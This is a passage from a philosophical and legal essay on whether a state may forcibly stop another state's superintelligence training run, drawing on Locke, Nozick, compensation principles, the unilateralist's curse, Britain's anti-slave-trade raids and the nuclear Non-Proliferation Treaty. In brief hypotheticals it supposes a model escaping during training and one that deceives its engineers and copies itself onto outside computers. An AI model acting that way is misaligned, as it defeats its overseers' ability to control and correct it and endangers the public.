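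State A would do better on the balance of interests, since saving everyone's life outweighs new medicines and a well-run power grid. But most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse a use of force, because the Commission's articles do not allow it to override peremptory rules. The plea might therefore cover a broken trade agreement or a cyber operation that interrupted the run without destroying anything, but not an air strike. The articles also leave open whether a state that acts out of necessity must pay for the damage. State A could offer in advance to compensate State B, since the payment would be very small compared with the harm from the catastrophe it says it is preventing.

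## Whether the danger justifies acting without consent

A state can lack a legal right to do something and still have a moral right to do it. The governments that wrote the UN Charter in 1945 wanted to prevent wars of conquest, and it would be surprising if their rules also gave the right answer about a machine that might kill everyone by accident. Advocates of enforcement can therefore set the law aside and argue as follows:

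1. Building superintelligence puts everyone at grave risk.
2. The people at risk have not consented to it.
3. People may defend themselves and others against a grave risk to which they have not consented.
4. So others may stop State B without its consent.

According to this argument, State B cannot object to being bound by a ban it never accepted when it is about to expose eight billion people to a danger they never accepted. In the same way, a tenant who keeps dynamite in a block of flats cannot excuse himself by saying that he never signed the rule against it, since his neighbours never agreed to the dynamite.

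*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this reasoning to the use of force. The article argues that if a state presses ahead despite international pressure, the signatories may have to attack it, even at the risk of war. If any cause could justify that, it says, "saving the human race ought to qualify".

The argument applies equally to State A if its own companies are building towards superintelligence. The people of State B never agreed to that risk either, and they have the same right to stop it. An enforcer can rely on the argument if it has given up superintelligence itself, but if it keeps building, it gives everyone else a reason to attack it, apart from any charge of hypocrisy.

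### How large the risk is and who has accepted it

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a median nearer 5%, but also reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also fear a loss of control, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they point readers to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself into superintelligence.

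Even a 5% risk is grave, and no government would license a power station with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone in the country. But these estimates cover AI in general over many years, and State A wants to stop one training run. OpenAI has already completed a run of about the same size, and no catastrophe has followed. Someone could put the overall risk at 10% and still think State B's run is almost certainly harmless.

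State A can reply that the danger comes from a long series of runs, each building on the last. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a philosophical defence of a minimal state, discusses how many acts that are each too minor to worry anyone can add up to a serious threat. Nozick thought it "unnecessarily stringent" to ban every such act, because some could go ahead safely. Someone then has to choose which acts to allow, and he saw that where people have no common government, nobody is clearly entitled to choose. The draft treaty makes such a choice by setting a limit of 10²⁴ operations. The limit may be sensible, but the parties would be choosing it for State B as well as for themselves.

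It is easier to show that the people at risk have not consented. No government has asked the world's population to accept a chance of extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

Lack of consent is not enough to condemn an activity, however, because drivers, airlines and chemical plants all endanger people who never agreed to it. Nozick discussed a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would accept ordinary risks of death from one another, since each gains the freedom to impose the same risks. That is a fair defence of driving but a weak defence of State B. A risk of extinction is not ordinary, and most people exposed to it live in countries that could not build superintelligence, so they gain no useful freedom in exchange.

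State B could add that stopping its project also affects people whom nobody consulted, such as patients who would have taken the drugs its model designed. Their loss matters, and a ban that lasted decades might lead to many deaths. But these patients have no right to a drug that State B has not yet invented, whereas everyone has a right not to be killed.

### Whether a risk justifies force

The idea that anyone may act against a common danger is old. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) argues that where people have no common government, each of them may enforce the law of nature, which forbids harming others in their "life, health, liberty, or possessions". Locke reasoned that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, so anyone, not only the victim, may "restrain, or where it is necessary, destroy things noxious" to mankind. He thought that the rulers of independent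 states are in this position towards one another, even if they have ordinary treaties with each other. On his account, State A needs neither State B's consent nor a mandate from anyone else to act against such a danger.

But Locke gave people this right against offenders, and State B has hurt nobody so far. Whether it counts as an offender depends on whether endangering people wrongs them even if no harm follows. Nozick, who worked in Locke's tradition, admitted that the tradition had no good answer. Under that tradition, even stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so no harm is too small to count, and Nozick could not find a principled way to decide how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights.

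He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, separately for each person exposed. A 0.1% chance that State B will kill everyone is then a 0.1% chance of death for each person, about eight times an American's yearly risk of dying on the road. Most people would not let a stranger impose that risk on them, but it is not vastly different from risks they already run. Extinction looks far worse than other dangers mainly when someone adds the deaths together or counts the generations that would never exist, and proponents of theories of individual rights are reluctant to do either.

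Nozick also asked why a country may attack a neighbour that is about to attack it, but not one that is merely growing stronger and might attack later. He suggested that what matters is whether the harm still depends on a further wrong decision, as it does when a growing power has yet to decide to attack. He used a thought experiment to reject the explanation that an imminent attack is simply more probable. Suppose a country's laboratories have produced a new device that will conquer its neighbour if it works, and a countdown to its use has begun, so the harm no longer depends on a further decision. Nozick thought that the neighbour could strike first, even if the device was no more likely to work than a growing power was to attack one day.

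This distinction helps State A if it fears an accident. If State B's model could escape during training, starting the run is like starting the countdown, because the disaster could then happen without anyone in State B making another decision. State B's good intentions wouldn't matter either, since Nozick allowed self-defence even against an attacker who is not responsible for his actions.

The same distinction counts against State A if it fears conquest. State B could finish its model and never use it against anyone, so State A would have to wait, even though waiting would leave it weaker. Nozick accepted that consequence, but the law of self-defence fits a fear of conquest better.

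Nozick's principle is therefore hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for total dominance is enough by itself to justify disruption. Nozick did allow others to stop an act planned as a step toward a wrong. Under his principle, others could stop a government that announced it would use superintelligence to dictate terms to its rivals, but not one that only wanted to avoid falling behind.

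He offered the principle tentatively, and it is harder to apply to AI than to a device with a timer. Perhaps the danger would begin only when State B connected the finished model to the internet. In that case, State B would still have a decision to make, and State A would have to wait for it. The MIRI team would reply that nobody can say in advance at which stage a model becomes dangerous. That is a reason to stop early, but it also means that State A cannot show that the danger has begun.

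### What State A would owe State B

Even if State A is permitted to stop the run, it may have to compensate those it stops. Nozick thought that someone who stops a stranger from playing Russian roulette on him owes the stranger nothing. He thought the same of neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using a dangerous process, if the manufacturer has other ways to make a living. But he thought that people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive must compensate that person for costs such as taxi fares, because almost everyone else drives and the person might have driven all their life without hurting anyone.

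Nozick drew a principle of compensation from such cases. People who gain safety by forbidding an act that only might cause harm must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages compared with the normal situation. Losing the most profitable of several good options does not count as a disadvantage in this sense.

How much State A owes therefore depends on what other countries normally have. Under a symmetrical ban, no country has superintelligence, so State B is like the manufacturer who has to use a safer process, and State A owes it nothing for the loss of superintelligence itself. But other countries would still use ordinary AI to design drugs and run power grids. If State A also denies State B the chips for that, as the draft treaty would, State B is more like the epileptic, and State A owes it those services or the means to buy them. On Nozick's principle, State B should get something like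 the computer access the MIRI team would offer it for joining, even if it never joins.

Under an asymmetrical ban, State A could owe State B enormous compensation. If State A and its allies came to rely on superintelligence for medicine, industry and defence, having its benefits would become normal, and State B would fall further behind every year. State A might have to share most of what its system produced, and it is hard to see what compensation would make up for State B being militarily helpless.

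The method of enforcement also matters. Suppose State B's data centre cost $10 billion and could also forecast the weather. If State A halted the training run with a cyber operation, State B would lose only the run. An air strike would also deprive State B of every harmless use of the machines, so State A would owe much more, and it could not compensate the technicians it killed. Likewise, State B cannot make its project acceptable by promising to pay for any damage, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

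State B may demand only limited compensation. Nozick argued that someone who refrains from endangering others can claim compensation only for what he loses by refraining, not whatever his neighbours would pay to be safe. Otherwise people could make a business of threatening others, as protection rackets do. A government that planned a training run only to sell its cancellation would therefore be owed little or no compensation.

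Nozick devised this principle as part of his defence of the state, which Warren (2026) argues fails at every step in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*. The principle can still be sound even if that defence fails. Governments already follow something like it when they slaughter a farmer's healthy cattle to contain an epidemic and then pay for the animals.

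### An illustrative calculation

Compensation does not justify a strike that does more harm than good. A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how much that judgement depends on them.

Suppose that a catastrophe caused by State B's project would kill all 8 billion people, and that a strike has a 20% chance of averting it. The chance isn't higher because State B might rebuild, or another country might make the same mistake. The strike also has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, which amounts to 5 million expected deaths.

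If the project has a 0.1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the strike saves 8 billion × 0.1% × 20%, or 1.6 million expected lives, which is fewer than it takes. At 10%, it saves 160 million. It breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%.

A 1% chance of war may be a reasonable assumption if State B is small, but not if it is a great power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American superintelligence project could provoke China or Russia to attack data centres and chip factories in the hope that any resulting war would stay limited. If there were a 20% chance that it did not, the expected deaths from war would rise to 100 million, and the strike would break even only if the risk of catastrophe were about 6%.

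| Chance that the project causes catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the strike | Net result with a 1% chance of war | Net result with a 20% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 3.4 million lost | 98.4 million lost |
| 1% | 16 million | 11 million saved | 84 million lost |
| 5% | 80 million | 75 million saved | 20 million lost |
| 10% | 160 million | 155 million saved | 60 million saved |

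Whether the danger justifies an attack depends on whose estimate of the risk is used. If the target is a great power, a government that puts the risk at 5% should hold back and one that puts it at 10% should attack, yet both figures are common among experts. State B, which thinks its project is safe, would put the risk close to zero.

The article on the book's website concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It argues that the evidence does not support such odds, and that leaders who understood the evidence would want a ban for their own sake. That may be true, but enforcement is needed only against a government that still disagrees, so State A cannot plan to bomb that government's country while assuming that the disagreement will disappear.

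The calculation leaves out the possibility that a strike would increase the danger, by driving State B's project underground or by persuading other governments that only superintelligence would protect them from attack. If a strike were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one, it would save nobody on balance. State A also has to compare the strike with sanctions and talks, not only with doing nothing. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent strengthens the case for a strike, but by so much that even a one-in-a-million suspicion could justify a war, and a rule that allowed this would protect no country from attack.

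The 500 million people who might die in the war have not consented to State A's strike. If people may defend themselves against grave risks that others impose on them, these people have a complaint against State A as well as against State B. State A can answer that it is reducing the total risk they face, which is a good answer if its estimate is right. But State B can say the same about its own project, because it expects its medicines to save lives.

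### Judges in their own cause

Locke expected people to object that his doctrine makes everyone a judge in their own cause. He granted that self-love makes people partial to themselves and their friends, and that passion and revenge carry them too far in punishing others. His remedy was a common government, which states do not have. State A's judgement is open to these doubts, since its companies would profit from the destruction of a competitor's laboratory and its generals would feel safer. State B calls the project safe, but its judgement is no more trustworthy, because it hopes to gain from the project.

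Locke still preferred this condition to life under a ruler who judges his own case and answers to nobody. Where nobody rules, he wrote, someone who judges wrongly "is answerable for it to the rest of mankind". On that view, State A may act on its own judgement only if it accepts that others may hold it to account afterwards.

Nozick was stricter, holding that people may resist punishment, even if they deserve it, until a reliable procedure has established their guilt. By the same reasoning, State B could object to a strike based on secret intelligence even if the intelligence was correct. State A would reply that it is preventing a disaster, not punishing anyone, and has no time for a trial. That reply is persuasive if the danger is days away, but State B's training run may last for months, which leaves time for someone other than State A to examine the evidence.

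Unbiased agents can also make errors. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who each want what is best for everyone and can take a drastic step alone. The agent who takes it will be the one with the highest estimate of its benefits, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay for the same reason.

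If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose ten states could each strike State B, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a strike is justified. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring that down to 5%, each state would have to cut its chance of error to about 0.5%.

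Governments that rely on the same intelligence reports and the same few experts will not make independent errors. They would tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance of a mistaken strike would be lower than 40%. But their agreement would also be weaker evidence that a strike was justified.

The same reasoning applies to building superintelligence, which several countries may soon be able to attempt. The country that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, so State A has good reason to discount State B's assurances. State B also has good reason to discount the alarm of the government most willing to bomb it, since that government is likely to be the one that most overestimates the danger.

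Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should act alone less often than their own judgement suggests. They can pool their information, follow existing law, or hold a vote and accept the result. An agent who cannot consult the others can ask what it would believe if its own estimate were the most extreme in the group. In one version of their model, four agents do best if each acts only when its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. If nine other governments able to strike State B have studied the same evidence and decided not to, State A should take their restraint as a sign that it may be wrong.

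The principle does not always favour restraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one agent can block a good step, as with vetoes in the Security Council. They also suggest that a group might reasonably exclude a country from its vote if that country is determined to go ahead whatever the result. Either State A or State B could lose its vote this way if it refused to be bound by the outcome.

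Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history does not clearly support their proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critic's reply, relies mainly on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Britain's campaign against the slave trade has as strong a claim to be one of those successes as anything else it did alone in the nineteenth century.

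### Britain and the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and the navy soon began stopping foreign slave ships too. In March 1816, the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* captured a French ship, *Le Louis*, off what is now Liberia. According to the law report of the High Court of Admiralty case, *Le Louis*, the crew had bargained for twelve slaves, and they killed eight of the cutter's men while resisting capture. A British court in Sierra Leone confiscated the ship, and the owners appealed to London. The Crown's lawyers replied that people who came to court with "hands stained with blood" could not ask for their property back.

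The judge, Sir William Scott, was an avowed abolitionist, according to Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*. In December 1817 he nevertheless ordered Britain to return the ship. He held that slave trading was not piracy, and that Britain had no right to search French ships in peacetime without France's agreement. He said a nation may not assume rights it does not have merely because it means to use them for a good purpose.

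Britain then relied on treaties that let it search the ships of Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. It paid for some of this cooperation: it had agreed in 1815 to give Portugal £300,000 for ships Britain had seized, and in 1817 it promised Spain £400,000. Joint courts decided what happened to captured ships. Enforcement by consent was slow and incomplete, but Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, found that these courts heard more than 600 cases between 1817 and 1871 and freed almost 80,000 people.

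The slave trade to Brazil continued, and in 1839, after Portugal had refused a stronger treaty, Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and British courts to confiscate them. Portugal gave in and signed a treaty in 1842. When an older search treaty with Brazil expired in 1845, Parliament passed a similar Act against Brazilian ships. Britain cited an 1826 treaty in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading as piracy, but Brazil denied that this gave British courts any authority over its citizens.

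For several years the Act of 1845 seemed to fail, and slavers were soon landing more than 50,000 captives a year in Brazil. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, seized and burned slave ships, and exchanged fire with a fort. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time enforced it. Arrivals fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851, and the trade soon ended, although slavery lasted until 1888. The timing suggests that the raids mattered, but historians disagree about how much, because Brazilian politicians also feared slave revolts and many planters owed money to the slave traders.

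If they did, they spared a great many people from slavery, and it is hard to wish that Britain had stayed out of Brazil's harbours. But a good result does not show that Britain had the right to act, any more than a drunk driver's safe arrival shows that he was fit to drive. If anything justifies the raids, it is what the British knew beforehand. They knew that the ships carried people who had not consented to being there, and that decades of diplomacy had failed to stop the trade. Those captives had a stronger claim on Britain than Brazil's government did. This defeats the view that nobody may ever enforce a moral rule on a state without its consent, even if Scott was right about the law.

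It does not follow that State A may bomb State B, because the two states disagree about whether the project will hurt anyone at all. The slave traders denied that their business was wrong, or that Britain was entitled to stop it, but they could not deny that it took captives. To prove what *Le Louis* was for, the Crown's lawyers pointed to the irons on board, the platforms and decks, and far more water and beans than the crew needed. An inspector in State B's data centre would find chips, and experts would disagree about what those chips would produce.

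Britain could also correct its mistakes, at least when nobody had died, by returning a ship and paying its owners. And it took little risk of a major war, because it used these methods against much weaker countries. The United States did not agree to let the British navy search its ships until 1862, and Parliament never passed an Act against American slavers like those of 1839 and 1845. Britain in 1850 was therefore close to the most favourable case in the calculation above, because the harm was certain and the chance of a large war was small.

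The American and British governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 also said they were acting against a grave danger. They found no stockpiles of the weapons they had described, and the war killed well over a hundred thousand people. The evidence of danger was better in Brazil in 1850 than in Iraq in 2003, though governments were confident in their cause both times.

State B's case would be closer to that of the slave ship if its model had already deceived its engineers and copied itself onto outside computers, and its government had continued anyway. Experts in neutral countries could then confirm the danger, and State A would have a strong moral case for destroying the machines if nothing milder would work. At the start of an ordinary training run, when State A has only its own estimate of the danger, it may refuse to sell chips and press others to refuse, but it is not justified in killing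 people.

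## The charge of hypocrisy

State B could admit that its training run is dangerous and still ask why State A should be the one to stop it. If State A's own companies are building the same technology, State B will call State A a hypocrite. This charge covers three complaints: that the enforcer keeps what it forbids others to have, that it promised something in return for other countries' restraint and did not provide it, and that it punishes its enemies for what it lets its allies do.

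A state can be guilty of one of these three complaints and innocent of the others. A state that openly keeps its weapons breaks no bargain if it never promised to give them up, and one that has disarmed can still ignore an ally's effort to build a bomb. States have faced all three complaints over nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Aschenbrenner and the draft superintelligence treaty both use the nuclear order as a model, so its record is relevant to their plans.

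### The 1967 line

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, which would mean giving up its arsenal. The cutoff doesn't depend on how carefully a country guards its bombs or how peacefully it behaves. Amending the treaty requires the approval of all five, so any one of them can block a change to the date.

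The other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, every party, including the five, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice held unanimously in 1996 that the parties must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them, but its opinion is not binding, and the treaty sets no deadline.

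The five therefore do not break the treaty merely by having nuclear weapons. They are open to the charge of hypocrisy because they joined the other parties, in the preamble, in wanting the "elimination from national arsenals" of these weapons.

Governments disagree about whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and American officials have cited such reductions as proof of good faith. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

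The states without nuclear weapons also gave up their best means of holding the five to the bargain. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, a majority of the parties could extend it permanently or for a fixed period. A fixed period would have let the states without nuclear weapons threaten to end the treaty if the five kept stalling. The parties extended it permanently, in return for promises that included a nuclear test ban treaty and efforts towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, and the zone does not exist.

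### India and Israel

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs* in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He argued that every country's security interests count equally. He asked why India's nuclear weapons would be dangerous if such weapons made the five recognized nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West. He said that some country's nuclear weapons already protected most of the world, with only Africa and southern Asia left out, and he called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

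Singh wrote that India could have lived with an undeclared nuclear option until 1995, when the treaty's indefinite extension made the five nuclear powers' arsenals legitimate for ever. He also complained about uneven enforcement. China had gone unpunished for helping Pakistan's weapons programme, he wrote, and the United States, while it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan, had kept denying that Pakistan had crossed the nuclear threshold.

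Singh's complaint about enforcement holds up well. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese company sold Pakistan parts for uranium centrifuges, and the United States decided not to impose sanctions. China's earlier help to Pakistan did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined only in 1992, but this sale came afterward. Singh's claim that the test-ban treaty imposed an obligation on India without its consent is weaker. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until India and 43 other named states ratify it, but India is free to refuse and has done so.

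The argument from equality doesn't support Singh's conclusion, either. If nobody should have nuclear weapons, unequal treatment is a reason for the five to give theirs up, not for India to build its own. India had said much the same for decades. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal pointed out that official Indian doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and that India was safer in early 1998 than it had been ten years before. Unfairness may not have been the main motive for the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* traces them to Indian leaders' belief that the country's security required the bomb, and to a strong public desire for international recognition.

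Ten years later the United States helped India get much of what it wanted. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 refused to supply countries outside the treaty unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the group exempted India. India kept its weapons, opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and repeated its pledge not to test. Supporters of the waiver said it brought more of India's reactors under inspection than before, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not let its scientists sell weapons technology abroad. But while the waiver eased India's complaint, it gave a new one to countries such as Brazil and Egypt, which had given up the bomb in exchange for access to the same trade.

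Israel has never joined the treaty either. It neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, though hardly anyone doubts that it has had them since the late 1960s. In 1969 President Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, privately agreed that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join so long as Israel did not test or announce its weapons. When the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, it also called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under international safeguards. Israel has not done so, and the Council has never penalised it. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review of the treaty over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

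Defenders of this record can point out that Iran joined the treaty and accepted inspections, whereas India and Israel never did, so only Iran broke the treaty's rules. That difference is real, but treating countries differently on that basis gives a government that wants the bomb a good reason not to join. The United States has not always indulged its allies, either. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, to end their weapons programmes.

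### The review conference of 2026

All three complaints came up at the treaty's latest review conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks. It was the third in a row without an agreed final statement.

The main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could "never" pursue or obtain nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Iran had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, but any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and "never" would seem to deny that right to Iran alone. The American delegate said that Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", had taken the other members hostage. Iran's delegate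 replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country, and that the nuclear powers were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to disarm.

Even if the two countries had settled that dispute, the statement would have committed the five to very little. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including:

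- references to the urgency of disarmament
- criticism of states that modernise or expand their arsenals
- language on no first use, meaning a promise not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep their weapons indefinitely

That last principle would have partly answered Singh's complaint about 1995. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" instead of negotiations. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that this is less than Article VI already requires, and accuses the five of using "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" to get it. The association campaigns for arms control, but *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), from the London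 think tank Chatham House, agrees that the five forced the changes. China, Russia and the United States cooperated on this even while accusing one another of reckless nuclear policies.

Russia also protected North Korea, a friendly state. The paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons was dropped from the draft after Russia objected, and its removal annoyed Japan and South Korea.

The states without nuclear weapons were more disappointed than rebellious. Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, said the six had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that if they did not keep their promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs. The smaller states won one argument, keeping the draft's support for the test-ban treaty despite American opposition.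 Chatham House expects many of them to conclude that the five now care about the Non-Proliferation Treaty only as a way to stop others from getting the bomb.

### Why states accept an unequal treaty

No party responded to the failure by leaving. The treaty has 191 parties, by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Governments that joined knew about the 1967 cutoff, because it is in the text, and in 1995 they chose to make the treaty permanent. They may still complain about Article VI, but it is harder for them to complain that the treaty treats them unequally.

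They had good reasons to accept those terms, because a treaty that favours five distant powers can still protect a country from its neighbour. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, each had a nuclear programme in the 1970s that worried the other. Each was better off without the bomb if it could be confident that the other would not build one either, and inspections could provide that confidence whether or not the United States disarmed.

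Nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than many people expected. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have them, and NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026), from an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, recalls fears of 30 or 40. The treaty is only part of the reason. Scheinman also mentions cooperation among the major powers and American promises to defend allies.

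Some states consented less freely than it appears. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. Ukraine joined in 1994 after agreeing to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia has since invaded it twice. For most members, the treaty is probably unfair but still much better than nothing. But a defence based on members' consent does not apply to India and would not apply to State B.

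### Losing the right to condemn

State A may be right that State B is reckless but lack what philosophers call the "standing" to say so. *Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, starts from a radio interview in which an Israeli ambassador said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked whether Israel was in a position to condemn such attacks, but did not argue that they could be justified. He distinguished two replies that can silence a critic without showing that the act was right: that the critic has done something just as bad, and that the critic shares responsibility for the act, perhaps by leaving the other side no better way to pursue its grievance.

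Such replies are easy to turn against the people who make them. A rejoinder also called *Casting the first stone* argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel, because anger had led him to make an unfounded charge. Similarly, India could say in 1998 that Japan and Australia condemned its tests while relying on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher, explains the loss of standing by appeal to equality. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism, and hypocrites protect that interest for themselves while ignoring it in others. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, think this cannot explain what is wrong with hypocritical blame that nobody else hears about, and offer a more general argument:

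1. Hypocrites are disposed to blame others, but not themselves, for breaking the same rule, and nothing justifies the difference.
2. In making this exception, they reject the idea that morality is impartial.
3. To reject that idea is to reject the moral equality of persons.
4. The right to blame other people rests on that equality.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
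6. So hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others for breaking that rule.

The example given for the fifth step is a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to claim his inheritance. This step is the most open to doubt, because a burglar who rejects other people's property rights does not lose the right to his own house. Fritz and Miller (2021) describe a rival explanation, that hypocrites lack standing because they do not take the rule seriously themselves.

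Their account has two consequences for enforcement. People who have broken a rule can regain their standing by blaming themselves as they would anyone else. People who spare a favourite lose their standing just as hypocrites do, as a mother might if she scolded one son and excused his equally guilty brother.

Macalester Bell, a philosopher who doubts that standing matters, objects that blame can also be petty, mean or arrogant, yet nobody concludes that petty people have lost the right to blame. Bell adds that people can learn from a corrupt critic as well as from a pure one. Fritz and Miller reply that arrogant people, unlike hypocrites, may hold themselves to the same rule as everyone else, and that Bell confuses the usefulness of blame with the right to blame.

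Even if Fritz and Miller are right, State A's hypocrisy takes away only its right to blame. A man who lets his own dog run loose may have no right to lecture his neighbour, but he may still pull the neighbour's dog off a child, because the child needs help whatever his record. Likewise, a hypocritical State A might lose the right to denounce State B as a rogue or to impose sanctions as a punishment, but it would keep any right it had to stop the run to save lives.

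Hypocrisy can still be evidence of what a state believes. Suppose State A announces that superintelligence will probably kill everyone but keeps building it. Either it does not believe what it says, or it thinks its own project is an exception. Other governments may not have access to State A's intelligence reports, but they can see what its companies are doing.

A broken bargain has more direct consequences. Under the law of treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend their own obligations. Morally, too, someone who does something in return for a promise may stop if the other side breaks it. If State B had given up its project in exchange for medicines that never arrived, it could say that State A had released it from the deal. It would still have to consider the people its project might kill, since they broke no promise.

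### Hypocrisy in a ban on superintelligence

Under a symmetrical ban, State A gives up superintelligence too, so most of the charge fails. The rest concerns a cutoff date, like the 1967 line. State A's companies have already trained models above the draft treaty's limit. If they may keep using those models while State B may never train one, the treaty's date decides who has them, however well State B behaves afterwards. State B might also use Cohen's second reply and say that it joined a race State A's companies had started. On Fritz and Miller's account, State A could restore its standing by admitting that its own race was reckless and acting against its own companies as readily as against State B.

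Under an asymmetrical ban, State A keeps technology it forbids to others, and its main defence is that only it can build the technology safely. On this view, the rule is that nobody may build superintelligence unsafely, and State A obeys it. We don't call surgeons hypocrites for cutting people open when the rest of us may not. Fritz and Miller define hypocrisy as requiring an unjustified difference in treatment, so they would have to accept this defence if it were true.

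But a surgeon has passed an examination that other people set, and anyone else who passes may operate too. State A would be judging its own competence. One way to test its sincerity is to ask whether it would still stop the run if State B adopted the same safety methods and let the same inspectors in. If it would, safety is not its reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail this test, since India cannot become a recognised nuclear power under it, however careful India is. The recognised powers have not always been careful themselves. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode.

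If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods would kill everyone, no country can build superintelligence safely and the defence is false. State A might then argue that somebody will build it, so the most careful country should get there first. That is a respectable argument for a country that cannot stop its rivals, but it fails if State A can enforce a ban on everyone else, because then no rival would build it first.

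The defence also doesn't address the fear of domination. A superintelligence that obeyed State A perfectly could still let State A dictate terms to State B. Singh asked why the five should be trusted with weapons that India should not have, and State B could ask the same about State A's superintelligence.

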